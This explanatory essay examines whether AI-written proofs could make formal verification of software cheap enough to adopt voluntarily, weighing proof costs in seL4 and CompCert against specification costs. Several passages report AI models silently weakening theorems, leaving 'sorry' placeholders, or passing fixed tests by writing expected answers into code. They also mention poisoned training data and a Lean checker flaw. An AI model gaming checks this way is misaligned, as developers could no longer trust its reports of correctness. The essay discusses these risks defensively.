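# Whether AI-written proofs could make formal verification cheap enough to be adopted voluntarily

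## What formal verification involves and why it has been expensive

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what the program must or must not do. A proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas testing checks only the inputs that are tried.

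Research groups tried to verify whole operating system kernels in the late 1970s, and in this century they have finished proofs for a kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. Yet formal verification remains mostly a research activity. Kleppmann (2025) noted in *Prediction*, a blog post about AI and verification, that few industrial engineers use it, even among those who write software for medical devices and aircraft. The main reason is its cost, which has several distinct parts. A very small program can illustrate most of them.

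### A small program and its proof

The program below returns the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It is a slightly modified version of *maximum.dfy*, an example file in Debian's Dafny package.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
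  var n := 1;
  while n < |a|
    invariant n <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. Given a list `a` whose length `|a|` is greater than zero, the result `m` must be a member of the list, and no element may exceed it. The code starts with the first number and goes through the list, keeping the largest number found so far. The `invariant` lines only help the proof and are part of neither the specification nor the code.

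Without `m in a`, the specification would require only that no element exceed the result, so a program that returned the largest number plus one would satisfy it. This mistake is easy to make. An array-maximum exercise on the Dafny tutorial page *Setup & Installation* has a specification with only the "no element exceeds it" clause. The exercise's code is correct, but some incorrect code would also satisfy that specification. The Debian file includes a lemma to rule this out. It states that any two numbers that satisfy both clauses for the same list must be equal, so the specification leaves exactly one possible answer. Dafny proves the lemma without help, but it cannot check whether the users wanted the largest number, the largest one below some limit, or the most recent one. A specification that captures what the people who need the software want is a *faithful* specification, and faithfulness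 is a matter of human judgement.

The list can have any length, so the loop can run any number of times, and no finite set of tests can cover every case. The proof instead uses the invariants to argue by induction. Before the first pass, `n` is 1 and `m` is the first element, so `m` is in the list and is at least as large as everything before position 1. Suppose that at the start of some pass `m` is at least as large as the first `n` elements. The pass compares `m` with the next element and keeps the larger, so afterwards `m` is at least as large as the first `n + 1`. When the loop stops, `n` equals the length of the list, so `m` is at least as large as every element, as the specification requires. The proof must also show that `a[n]` never reads beyond the end of the list and that the loop stops, which it does because `n` rises by one on each pass while the length does not change.

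A careful reader can follow that argument on paper. For a program of thousands of lines, though, the argument runs to thousands of pages, and nobody can be trusted to read it without missing something. A proof checker does the reading instead. It is a small piece of software that accepts a fully spelled-out proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of the logic, no matter who or what wrote it. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the manual for the proof software Lean, a successful check establishes that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant.

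So a checked proof still depends on things that nobody has proved, including the specification, the checker and the formal model. The formal model is the mathematical description of the program, language or processor that the proof is about. If it describes C incorrectly, for example, a proof about C code may not hold when the code runs. These three things, and anything else that must be right for the proof to mean something, make up the *trusted base*.

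### Proof assistants and annotation-based tools

Two families of tools produce such proofs, and they make different demands on the programmer.

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person supplies the argument and the software fills small gaps and checks the result. Donaldson (2026), looking back on a career that moved from formal methods to testing, describes this as the highly manual end of the field. A user with enough time can express the reason why a program is correct, however intricate it is. But the work is slow, and its length is hard to predict. According to Donaldson, a user never knows how close a proof is to being finished, because a minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery that every theorem depending on it must then carry, or a subtle flaw in a definition may make the desired result false as stated.

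Dafny belongs to the other family. The programmer writes the specification and some annotations, the tool converts the annotated program into logical formulas, and an SMT solver automatically searches for proofs of those formulas. The solver often fails until the programmer adds more annotations, as an example on the Dafny project's blog shows. A short program computes the whole-number square root of `N` by starting `r` at 0 and adding 1 for as long as `(r+1)*(r+1) <= N`. The specification requires `r*r <= N < (r+1)*(r+1)`. Both the program and the specification are correct, but Dafny fails to prove that the program meets the specification. It can prove `N < (r+1)*(r+1)`, because the loop stops exactly when that becomes true. It can't prove `r*r <= N`, because the solver has no record of what was true of `r` during the loop. Adding the line `invariant r*r <= N` completes the proof.

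Finding that line takes a feel for loops and logic that most programmers have never needed, and the Dafny blog describes this as a barrier to wider use. The solvers are also sensitive to small changes in the code. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can make a working proof fail or time out, and that engineers at Amazon Web Services, a heavy user of Dafny, found the problem growing with their codebase until it delayed deployments. Annotation-based tools therefore save a great deal of labour on code that suits them, but they offer less control than proof assistants when the reasoning is complex. Most of the cost figures in this field come from seL4 and CompCert, which both used proof assistants.

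### What a verified system costs: the case of seL4

To formally verify a program, somebody has to write the specification, build or borrow a formal model of the programming language, and write the proof. Checking the proof takes computer time, and a person has to work out exactly what the computer checked. Later changes to the code or the specification can break the proof, and somebody then has to fix it (*proof repair*). All of this depends on trained staff, who are scarce. A technology that cuts one of these six costs won't necessarily cut the others.

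The best record of how code and its proof compare comes from seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, while the proof, with its supporting libraries, has about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years.

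The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The top one, the abstract specification, gives the effect of each system call without describing how the kernel achieves it. The middle one, an executable specification, contains all the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The bottom one is the C code. The team proved that each description permits everything the one below it can do. Klein and colleagues break down the effort as follows.

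| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2 person-years |
| Executable specification (setting up the translation) | 3 person-months |
| C implementation | 2 person-months |
| Reusable tools: language frameworks, proof automation, libraries | about 9 person-years |
| Proof linking the abstract and executable specifications | 8 person-years |
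| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | under 3 person-years |

The last three rows make up the 20 person-years. The design and coding of the kernel come on top, at 2.2 person-years.

From these totals, Kleppmann calculates that each line of C took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. That rate is fair for seL4, the first verified kernel, but nearly half of the effort went into tools that a second project could reuse. The work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, closer to a quarter of a person-day per line. Klein and colleagues forecast that a team that already knew the method would need 6 person-years to verify a new kernel and 8 for the whole project, about twice what a standard estimating tool gives for building such a kernel with no assurance.

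The dollar cost of formal verification appears lower than its reputation suggests. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the 2009 seL4 paper, on his personal blog, microkerneldude, put seL4's cost at under $400 per line. That was only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified kernel from a similar university setting. The multiple depends on the baseline. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, a later paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues from the seL4 team, estimated that verification cost less than full high-assurance certification but about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded software, and ordinary engineering is what verification would have to compete with for most software.

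Much of the argument about AI depends on the table's specification row, which lists four person-months, less than 2% of the proof effort. UCLA Secure Unix, in the late 1970s, was similarly lopsided, finishing 90% of its specification and only 20% of its proofs in five person-years. But the four months produced only a first version of seL4's specification. While proving the link between the abstract and executable specifications, the seL4 team made some 300 changes to the abstract one and 200 to the executable one, and about half of those changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design. The table therefore counts much of the debugging as proof effort.

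The specification is 4,900 lines long in Isabelle, about a third of the length of the C code once translated into the same notation. The 9 person-years spent on tools and other work that later projects could share include the formal model of C, which is not listed separately.

Checking a proof takes little human labour, but AI-written proofs call for some extra caution at this stage. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones, and recommends running them in a sandbox and through several independently written checkers. In July 2026, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed a flaw that let malicious code get a proof of any statement, even a false one, past Lean's checker. An attacker could exploit the flaw even under the recommended procedure. One of the independent checkers did not share it, but had a separate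 bug that an attacker could exploit in the same proof. Flaws like these seem a small risk compared with a bad specification, and developers can fix them once for all users.

Upkeep can be expensive: one change to less than 5% of seL4's code cost about a person-year of re-verification.

The remaining cost is staff. Kleppmann's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like those for seL4, a skill that takes PhD-level training. Donaldson disputes an old counterargument, which he attributes to Anthony Hall's essay "Seven Myths of Formal Methods", that formal methods consist mostly of writing specifications and that any working engineer can learn the mathematics for that. In his experience, specifications are harder to write than Hall allowed, and most of the tools require proofs as well. The shortage of staff raises every other cost and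 limits how much verification can be done at any price.

### Why proofs outgrow programs

A second measurement comes from CompCert, the verified C compiler, which has 42,000 lines of Rocq. By Donaldson's breakdown, around 6,000 of these are the compiler, 4,000 describe the languages involved and 32,000 are the correctness proof. That is a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler. (The Dafny blog gives a ratio of eight, which these figures do not support.) The comparable ratio for seL4 is about 19, counting only the 165,000 lines that link the specifications and the code. CompCert's ratio is lower partly because its developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language and could reason about it directly, whereas the seL4 team had to reason about C, with its pointers and shared memory, through a formal model.

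The evidence suggests that proofs grow faster than in proportion to the statements they prove, so a project manager can't estimate proof length by multiplying by a fixed ratio. *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof between them, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. It measured the size of a statement by the number of distinct definitions the statement relies on, and found that proof length grows roughly with the square of that number, so doubling the number of definitions makes the proof about four times as long.

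How seL4's proof effort was distributed suggests a reason. Eighty per cent of the work on the upper link went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every system call. To prove an invariant about the scheduler's queue, for example, Klein and colleagues had to show that no other pointer operation anywhere in the kernel could damage the queue. Every feature therefore has to be checked against every invariant, so the work grows roughly with the number of features multiplied by the number of invariants.

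Klein and colleagues give three caveats to the quadratic rule in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The constant *c* varies widely between projects. In most cases, the fit is much weaker unless one excludes definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. Another group examined the whole public archive of Isabelle proofs and found the pattern in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software verification was well represented among the best fits.

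The same paper also reports that, in seL4, the effort to write a proof rises in proportion to the proof's length, and the length of a specification rises in proportion to the length of the code. Together, these findings suggest that total effort grows with the square of the system's size, though the three studies behind them measured slightly different things and Klein and colleagues do not offer a formula for prediction. seL4 has under 10,000 lines, which is small by the standards of ordinary software, and if the relationship held, a program ten times its size would need a hundred times the proof effort. Designers could avoid this by splitting the program into parts whose proofs do not depend on one another, but according to Donaldson, the seL4 team found that the interfaces between parts are rarely small or stable enough to allow it.

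### When a developer will pay

Verification can expose serious defects. Before the proof about seL4's C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the implementation. The proof found another 144. Many were simple typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many of these could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The Dafny blog cites an estimate that faulty software in general cost the United States $2.08 trillion in 2020.

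No single developer faces that total, though. What matters to a firm deciding whether to verify its own product is narrower, and fits in a line:

*A developer verifies when the losses it would itself avoid exceed the cost.*

Kleppmann makes essentially this point, and adds that for most systems the comparison has favored going without proof. The word "itself" matters because users bear much of the harm from bugs, and a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker (an *externality*) does not enter the decision. But Kleppmann thinks proof would usually not have been worthwhile even if developers had paid for every bug. That is easy to believe, since proof has taken half a person-day per line and only a few hundred people have been qualified to do it.

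One response is a legal or hardware-enforced mandate that a system be verified before it can be sold or run. The other is to wait for the price to fall. Language models can now write proofs, which together with the tools for them made up by far the largest part of seL4's recorded cost. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring verification into the mainstream for this reason. If AI writes the proofs, developers will still have to pay for specification, upkeep and expertise. Will the total cost fall far enough for them to adopt verification voluntarily, or will it still take a mandate?

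## The case that cheap proofs will bring voluntary adoption

Kleppmann does not discuss mandates in his prediction of December 2025, but if he is right, there is much less need for one. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so developers go without proofs.
2. Language models will soon write proofs with no expert guiding them, which will make proofs far cheaper.
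3. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so nobody has to trust the model.
4. Developers who let AI write their code need something to replace human review, and proofs can replace it.
5. The obstacle that remains will be culture, because engineers will need time to realise that verification has become practical.

The claim about the checker is largely a matter of logic, but the other four are empirical, and the one about language models was a forecast. When Kleppmann made it, a specialist still had to guide the model through a proof, and he extrapolated to full automation within a few years. The developers of F*, a programming language built for verification, think much of this has already happened. Their *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* says that automated proof has "largely become a reality" because of the models that appeared in late 2025. How much this has lowered the price of a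 proof has to be measured.

### Why language models are good at writing proofs

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. In the square-root program described earlier, the only hard part was thinking of the line `invariant r*r <= N`. A language model can suggest twenty candidate lines, and Dafny will reject those that do not hold, so nineteen wrong guesses waste only some computer time. Donaldson describes the model as a tireless but fallible generator of candidates. He also answers the objection that language models should fail at finding proofs because proof search is intractable in general. His sense is that writing a proof is more like programming, which models are good at, than like solving a worst-case search problem.

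The checker also reports a mistake as soon as the model makes it. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a September 2025 post from the formal methods company Galois, describes an AI agent that drafts a proof, runs Lean, reads the error messages, works out what might be wrong and tries again. Lean's strictness makes it miserable for people to use, but gives an agent detailed feedback at every step. Ordinary code offers much less feedback, since a faulty program may compile, pass its tests and fail a year later. The process also needs little supervision. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, describes leaving a model to work overnight and finding whole lemmas finished in the morning.

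The form of the feedback may matter. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, prefers proof assistants to automatic solvers because they show the model the current goal and what changed after each step. He argues that a solver that returns only pass or fail gives the model nothing to learn from. He has an interest in the comparison, and it seems overstated, because F* relies on a solver and its developers report that agents now write large verified programs in F* and Dafny as well as in Lean.

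AI-written proofs also don't usually need to be elegant. *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on the programming blog ImperialViolet, points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters. The post gives two exceptions. A well-structured proof is easier to repair when the code changes, and a proof that is too complicated can make the checker run out of memory.

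AI developers can also use the checker's verdict to train models. The model attempts many theorems, the checker marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of proof that passed. The marks are dependable, and nobody has to grade by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained this way with Lean. Because every attempt has to be checked, the checker's speed limits how much a model can learn in a given time, according to de Moura in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*. Models trained only on whether a proof passes tend to write long, convoluted proofs, which could be harder for people to maintain.

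None of this carries over neatly to specifications, because no checker can tell a model that a specification is unfaithful.

### An untrusted prover behind a trusted checker

Optimists have an unusually good answer to the worry that AI-written proofs will look right but be wrong. A checker's acceptance means the same thing whether the proof came from a professor or from a model that makes things up. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, wrote in its call for research proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI." A developer can therefore use whichever model is cheapest, or several at once, without first establishing that any of them is reliable.

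The argument has two conditions, and the more familiar one is that the checker works. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because the checker is a small, verified program. That claim is a little too strong, given the flaw that Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. De Moura wants a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough to audit completely, with independent versions in other programming languages. When two versions disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and Lean (2026) presents this as a way to find bugs that neither version would reveal alone. De Moura adds that the company selling the AI should not also control the checker, because of the conflict of interest. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2026) observed that people with enough confidence in their proof-checking software have been happily letting language models write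 proofs.

The other condition is that the model proves the statement it was supposed to prove. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier. In the program that finds the largest number in a list, a model that could not find the right invariants might delete the line requiring that no element exceed the result. Dafny would then correctly accept the proof, because the program satisfies the remaining specification. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and the ImperialViolet post describes checking that none remained.

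The argument holds if developers check for weakened theorems and leftover `sorry`s. They can catch a weakened theorem by settling the specification before the model starts and checking afterwards that it hasn't changed. This check has to include every definition the specification relies on, because changing a definition can change what a theorem means without changing its text. A leftover `sorry` doesn't change the specification, so developers have to look for it separately, in the proof and in every lemma the proof uses.

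### AI-written code and the demand for proof

In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, a short newsletter, Kleppmann expects AI to increase the demand for verification as well as cut its price. Kleppmann notes that carefully reviewing AI-generated code by hand uses up much of the time the AI saved. With a proof, a developer could use the code without reading it, much as programmers today ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

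De Moura made the same case in February 2026, citing reports from Google and Microsoft that AI was generating 25–30% of their new code and arguing that review could not keep up. He considers tests a weak substitute because an AI system can pass a fixed set of them by writing the expected answers into the program. It can't do that with a proof that covers every input. He also worries that attackers could tamper with a model's training data so that the model writes code with subtle flaws. A specification offers some protection because it defines correct behaviour independently of the model.

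If this is right, developers have more reason to use proofs, which would save hours of review and testing as well as prevent losses from bugs. De Moura goes further and expects verification to stop being a cost at all. Certification for aircraft, cars and medical devices takes years, and he thinks verified code could cut this to weeks, although regulators would also have to accept proofs in place of the evidence they ask for now.

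In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, Minsky (2026) writes that for 25 years he told people that his employer, the trading firm Jane Street, was not interested in formal methods, but that he no longer does. The firm says it changed its mind because proofs could ease the bottleneck in checking AI agents' code and give the agents better feedback. No law pushed it to do so. But Jane Street has deep control over its programming language and employs programmers who are ready for formal methods, so it is a poor guide to the average software company.

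The argument about review relies on the weak assumption that developers would otherwise review the code. De Moura himself quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on accepting every change an AI proposes without reading it. A proof saves no review time for someone who works like that, so the decision to use verification again depends on what bugs cost. A proof also replaces review only for the properties in the specification. If it shows that a program never reads outside its own memory, somebody still has to check that the program does its job.

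### Attackers with AI

Galois, which sells formal verification, bases its case on security. Its post *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a race to find bugs with AI, because they have to find every bug while attackers need only one good one. The post's main example is Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this terrifying because attackers can use similar models.

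The number alone doesn't establish that, because those 423 bugs are gone and Mozilla can run the same models on new code before releasing it. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, makes a better argument in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. She grants that bug-finding models help attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders must also install each fix on machines that run old software or can't easily be switched off, and attackers can exploit the delay. Installing a verified component would be just as slow, but it would rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

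ARIA gives another reason to think defenders could win outright. An attacker who works only by sending data to a system needs an input that makes the code do something its designers did not intend. If the designers specify everything the code may do, and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. ARIA excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels from this claim, and estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It says that whether this approach is practical at scale is a hypothesis, which its £20 million programme is meant to test.

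As attackers improve, leaving bugs in software becomes more harmful. This gives a software maker a reason to pay for proofs voluntarily only to the extent that the attacks hurt the maker rather than its customers.

### Verification as a background service

Don Syme, a principal researcher at GitHub Next, the code-hosting company's research group, makes the most ambitious version of the optimists' case. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) presents a scheduled workflow in which AI agents study a repository, write specifications for its code and prove theorems about it in Lean, with almost no human labour. The agents also decide what to specify, which Kleppmann leaves to the developer, perhaps with AI translating between formal and ordinary language.

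If that works well, adoption becomes a much smaller decision. A company would switch on a tool, pay for the computing and read the reports. It would not have to hire specialists, plan a verification project or have its engineers learn Lean. The weak point is again the specification. Agents that infer a program's purpose from its code and documentation may prove only that the program does what it already does, including its bugs. Syme's version depends far more than Kleppmann's on whether AI can write faithful specifications, which is an empirical question.

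### What the optimists concede

Donaldson (2026) is more guarded, and his view carries some weight because he left formal methods for testing after years of failing to make them scale. He regards the frontier models of late 2025 as a step change in formal proof. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. He thinks formal methods "might finally have their day", but he expects AI to help with some of their problems much more than others.

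He sees the biggest gains in writing proofs and in repairing them after code changes. He is less sure about fully automatic tools, such as those that explore every state a program can reach, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components and a language model can't reduce it. AI also makes prototype tools for real programming languages easier to build, though he leaves open whether it will produce good software that lasts. He expects many more people to know enough to be effective but fewer to have deep expertise, because people learn a difficult formalism partly by getting stuck. These gains go only to those who can access the best models and pay for the computing.

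Other optimists name further obstacles that cheap proofs leave in place. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that the field has dozens of incompatible formal models of C, and that proofs built on one rarely combine with proofs built on another. The ImperialViolet post suggests that proof effort may grow so fast in larger systems that even modern AI models can't keep up, which would fit the roughly quadratic growth found in older projects.

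Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to specifications, which he concedes still take expertise and careful thought. But he argues that writing a specification is vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. This fits seL4's record, but the comparison is with handwritten proofs. If AI makes proofs nearly free, specifications could account for most of the remaining cost, even if that cost is modest.

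He also accepts that bugs are partly an externality. This matters less as proofs get cheaper. Suppose that a product's bugs will do $1 million of harm, of which the developer bears $100,000, and that a proof would prevent all of it. The developer won't buy the proof at $500,000, even though it is worth that much to society, but will at $50,000. However, the full price includes specification and upkeep, and it may never fall far enough for a developer who bears almost none of the harm.

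If Kleppmann is right to suspect that culture will soon be the limiting factor, adoption should rise across most kinds of software some time after the price of verification falls. If externalities are the larger obstacle, adoption should stay low wherever users bear most of the harm from bugs, even after engineers have learned that verification is practical.

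## The case that specifications will keep verification expensive

In Kleppmann's case for voluntary adoption, somebody still has to decide what to prove. He thinks the cost of this is modest. The opposing view is that it is large, that better proof automation does not reduce it, and that verification will therefore stay too expensive for most software.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a concurrent queue, a list that several threads of a program add to and take from at the same time. Someone has to choose which property of the queue to prove. It could be memory safety (the queue never touches memory it shouldn't), FIFO ordering (items leave in the order they arrived), linearizability (each operation appears to happen at a single instant,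 even when several overlap) or lock freedom (one stalled thread can't hold up all the others). A queue can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a queue protected by a single lock can be linearizable and still freeze when the thread holding the lock stalls.

The specification must also state its assumptions, such as whether a request for memory can fail, which operations the hardware completes in one indivisible step, in what order one processor core can see another's writes, and whether a function that the queue calls can call the queue again before the first call has finished. If the proof assumes that memory never runs out, and on the real device it does, the theorem is still true but the device may crash. An AI model could choose the assumptions, but the checker can't detect a bad choice.

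Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, so they benefit if it stays valuable. But researchers who want to automate the work reach a similar conclusion. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on generating specifications with AI, calls specification "a fundamental barrier" that matters more as AI gets better at writing code and proofs.

### How much cheaper proofs can save

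Suppose verifying a program costs 100 units, 80 for the proof and 20 for the specification. If proofs become 100 times cheaper, the proof cost falls to 0.8 and the total to 20.8. If they become 1,000 times cheaper, the total falls to 20.08. Cheaper proofs alone cannot bring the total below 20. In general, if proof makes up a share *p* of the original cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the new cost is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of the original, which never falls below 1 − *p*.

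Specification makes up 96% of the 20.8-unit total, so it is the bottleneck. But the total has also fallen by almost four-fifths, from 100 units. A developer who expects verification to avoid 30 units of losses would have refused at the old price and will accept at the new one. One who expects to avoid 10 units will refuse at both, and better proof automation won't change that. So the pessimists have to show that specification costs more than most developers would gain from verification, not just that it is the bottleneck.

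The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't make specifications cheaper. Wayne, a formal methods consultant, gave some support for this in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026). He found that AI-written specifications mostly state obvious properties, but said this might soon be out of date.

The 80 and 20 are invented. The records of seL4 give real numbers, but the answer depends on what counts as specification.

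| Work counted as specification | Work counted as proof | Specification's share | Cost after proofs become 100 times cheaper (from 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | All proof work, including reusable tools | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| Abstract specification | Proof work specific to seL4 | 2.9% | 3.9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications, and the Haskell prototype | Proof work specific to seL4 | 19% | 19.8 |

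Tolmach and Klaus write that specifying seL4 took years of expert work. That fits the records only if the two person-years spent on the prototype count as specification, as in the last row. But the seL4 team also used the prototype to design and test the kernel, which they would have had to do even without verification. The first two rows therefore seem fairer, and on those figures cheap proofs would have removed at least 96% of the cost.

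However, the team made hundreds of changes to the specifications while working on the proofs, and that time was recorded as proof work. If a quarter of the eight person-years spent linking the abstract and executable specifications went into working out what the kernel should do, the specification's share of the seL4-specific work would be about 21%, close to the invented example. Nobody recorded how the time was divided, so the evidence from seL4 is inconclusive, but it gives the pessimists little direct support. Their best reply is that a microkernel is unusually easy to specify.

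### Three kinds of specification

The cost of a specification depends on where it comes from. Some specifications state properties that users want from almost any program, such as "never crashes". Some restate an existing public standard, such as the definition of a cipher or a file format. Others describe a purpose particular to one product.

Universal properties, the ones every program should have, take the least work to specify. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne argues that even developers who don't know exactly what the customer wants can assume the customer doesn't want random crashes or security holes. Experts can define such a property once for a programming language, and every program in that language can reuse the definition. The Rust compiler already checks ordinary Rust code for memory errors this way, without the programmer writing a specification. If proofs become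 nearly free, specification should not keep this sort of verification expensive. But a program can have every universal property and still send a payment to the wrong person.

Public standards spread the cost in a similar way, since one formal definition of a cipher can serve everyone who implements it. Mike Dodds, who has scoped many verification projects for Galois, offers a thought experiment in *Specifications Don't Exist*. If aliens threatened to destroy humanity unless it verified GCC, a widely used C compiler, within a year, he thinks enough money and mathematicians could do it, because people know what a correct compiler is. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, he thinks nobody could say what to prove. Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive", and AI-written proofs could reduce that expense.

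He thinks verification suits systems whose specifications are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, stable as the system changes, and acceptable to both designers and users. Such systems also have a clear boundary with everything outside them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels meet these conditions, and formal verification has succeeded on them. This explains why seL4 was cheap to specify even though its developers had no public standard to copy.

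But a published standard saves work only if the people who implement it largely agree on what it means. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but people tend to blame the software when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair files that break the standard, and each does it slightly differently. In one large collection, Galois could not classify most of the files as clearly good or clearly bad. The company spent several years formalising PDF for SafeDocs, a US defence research programme, but according to Dodds, the resulting specification neither matches what real PDF readers do nor captures what they should do.

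The pessimists' case is strong for specifications particular to one product. Wayne gives the example of the requirement "all messages are logged". Does it cover every message sent, or only those that reach the system? Should the log contain each message exactly once, or at least once? May a logged message later disappear? What should happen if the server fails while writing one? Privacy law may also require the company to delete some of the messages. No library or standards body can answer these questions for the company, and another company with the same requirement might answer them differently.

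Often nobody has yet worked out exactly what the system should do. When Dodds asked clients for a specification, some gave him two slides and others a 7,000-page requirements document. If he reported that the system did something the document ruled out, they might tell him that it didn't matter or that the team had changed it six months earlier. When he asked whether the specification should allow some behaviour, clients often said they had never thought about it. Much of the cost of writing a specification is the time of people who know the business, and a better prover doesn't reduce it.

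Clients also need to understand what they have bought. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds describes a project to verify parts of LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library, for which Galois wrote a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what the proofs meant. Understanding them took a technical client with plenty of time. He has also seen caveats get lost as engineers explain results to executives and executives explain them to the public, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. Explaining the proofs was a problem even for cryptography, which is among the easiest things to specify.

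### Is specification hard?

Hall (1990) made the opposite claim in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, writing that "the mathematics for specification is easy". He argued that it takes only set theory and logic, and that people with high-school mathematics can learn to write excellent specifications. He estimated that even people with little mathematical background would need less than a week to learn the theory, plus a week or two for a particular notation. But he thought most engineers would never do proofs easily and doubted that machines would help much, a forecast that AI has overturned.

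Hall's main evidence was a set of software engineering tools that his company, Praxis, built from a formal specification without proving anything about the code. The specification ran to about 340 pages and defined about 280 operations. About 30% of the project's effort came before implementation started, which Hall says is more than usual. He warns that this phase is hard to manage because people try and discard many ideas, and progress is difficult to see at first.

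Donaldson disputes Hall's claim, and Wayne calls finding the right specification one of the biggest challenges in formal methods. They disagree with Hall less than it seems, because Hall also says that the main difficulty is connecting the real world to the mathematics. Wayne similarly says that people think of their requirements in human rather than mathematical terms.

Hall and Dodds disagree about whether formality makes specification harder. Hall thinks choosing the right things to model is a problem for any specification, in any notation. If so, much of the cost shouldn't be attributed to verification, because the developers would have had to make the same decisions later, while coding or fixing bugs. He reports that productivity on the Praxis project exceeded the company's usual estimates and that later phases were shorter, but he admits that nobody had built the same software both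 with and without a formal specification and compared the costs. Dodds thinks formality does add work, because a formal specification requires a top-down view of the system that its engineers usually lack and don't otherwise need. An informal document, he argues, can help people work together even if it is vague, incomplete or wrong.

Each seems right about some decisions. One of Hall's examples is what should happen to a task when a user deletes its last document. Users will see the result, so somebody has to decide, and deciding early probably saves money. But when a client says that a discrepancy doesn't matter, resolving it in the specification only adds cost. A formal specification can leave such cases open, as Hall points out, but someone first has to work out which ones are safe to leave open.

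### Using cheap proofs to test specifications

The best reply to the pessimists is that cheap proofs make specifications easier to get right. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, a September 2026 blog post about the falling cost of formal proofs, accepts that the bottleneck moves to the specification but adds that it is now much easier to revise a statement and try again. When an attempt takes an hour instead of months, a flaw in the specification does much less damage, and the developer can treat the first version as a draft.

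Dodds describes a case of this in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. While he was using an AI agent to formalise one of his old papers, a theorem turned out to be false because of how he had chosen to represent some data. He decided to change the representation, and the agent rewrote the affected definitions and proofs, though it needed close supervision and first tried an approach that failed.

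If proofs are cheap, clients can also ask for a stronger theorem without first working out whether a weaker one is good enough. Galois proved its LibCrypto theorems once for a fixed set of key sizes and again for keys of any size, and the second version took nearly as much work as the first. A client on a budget might have had to decide whether the fixed sizes were enough.

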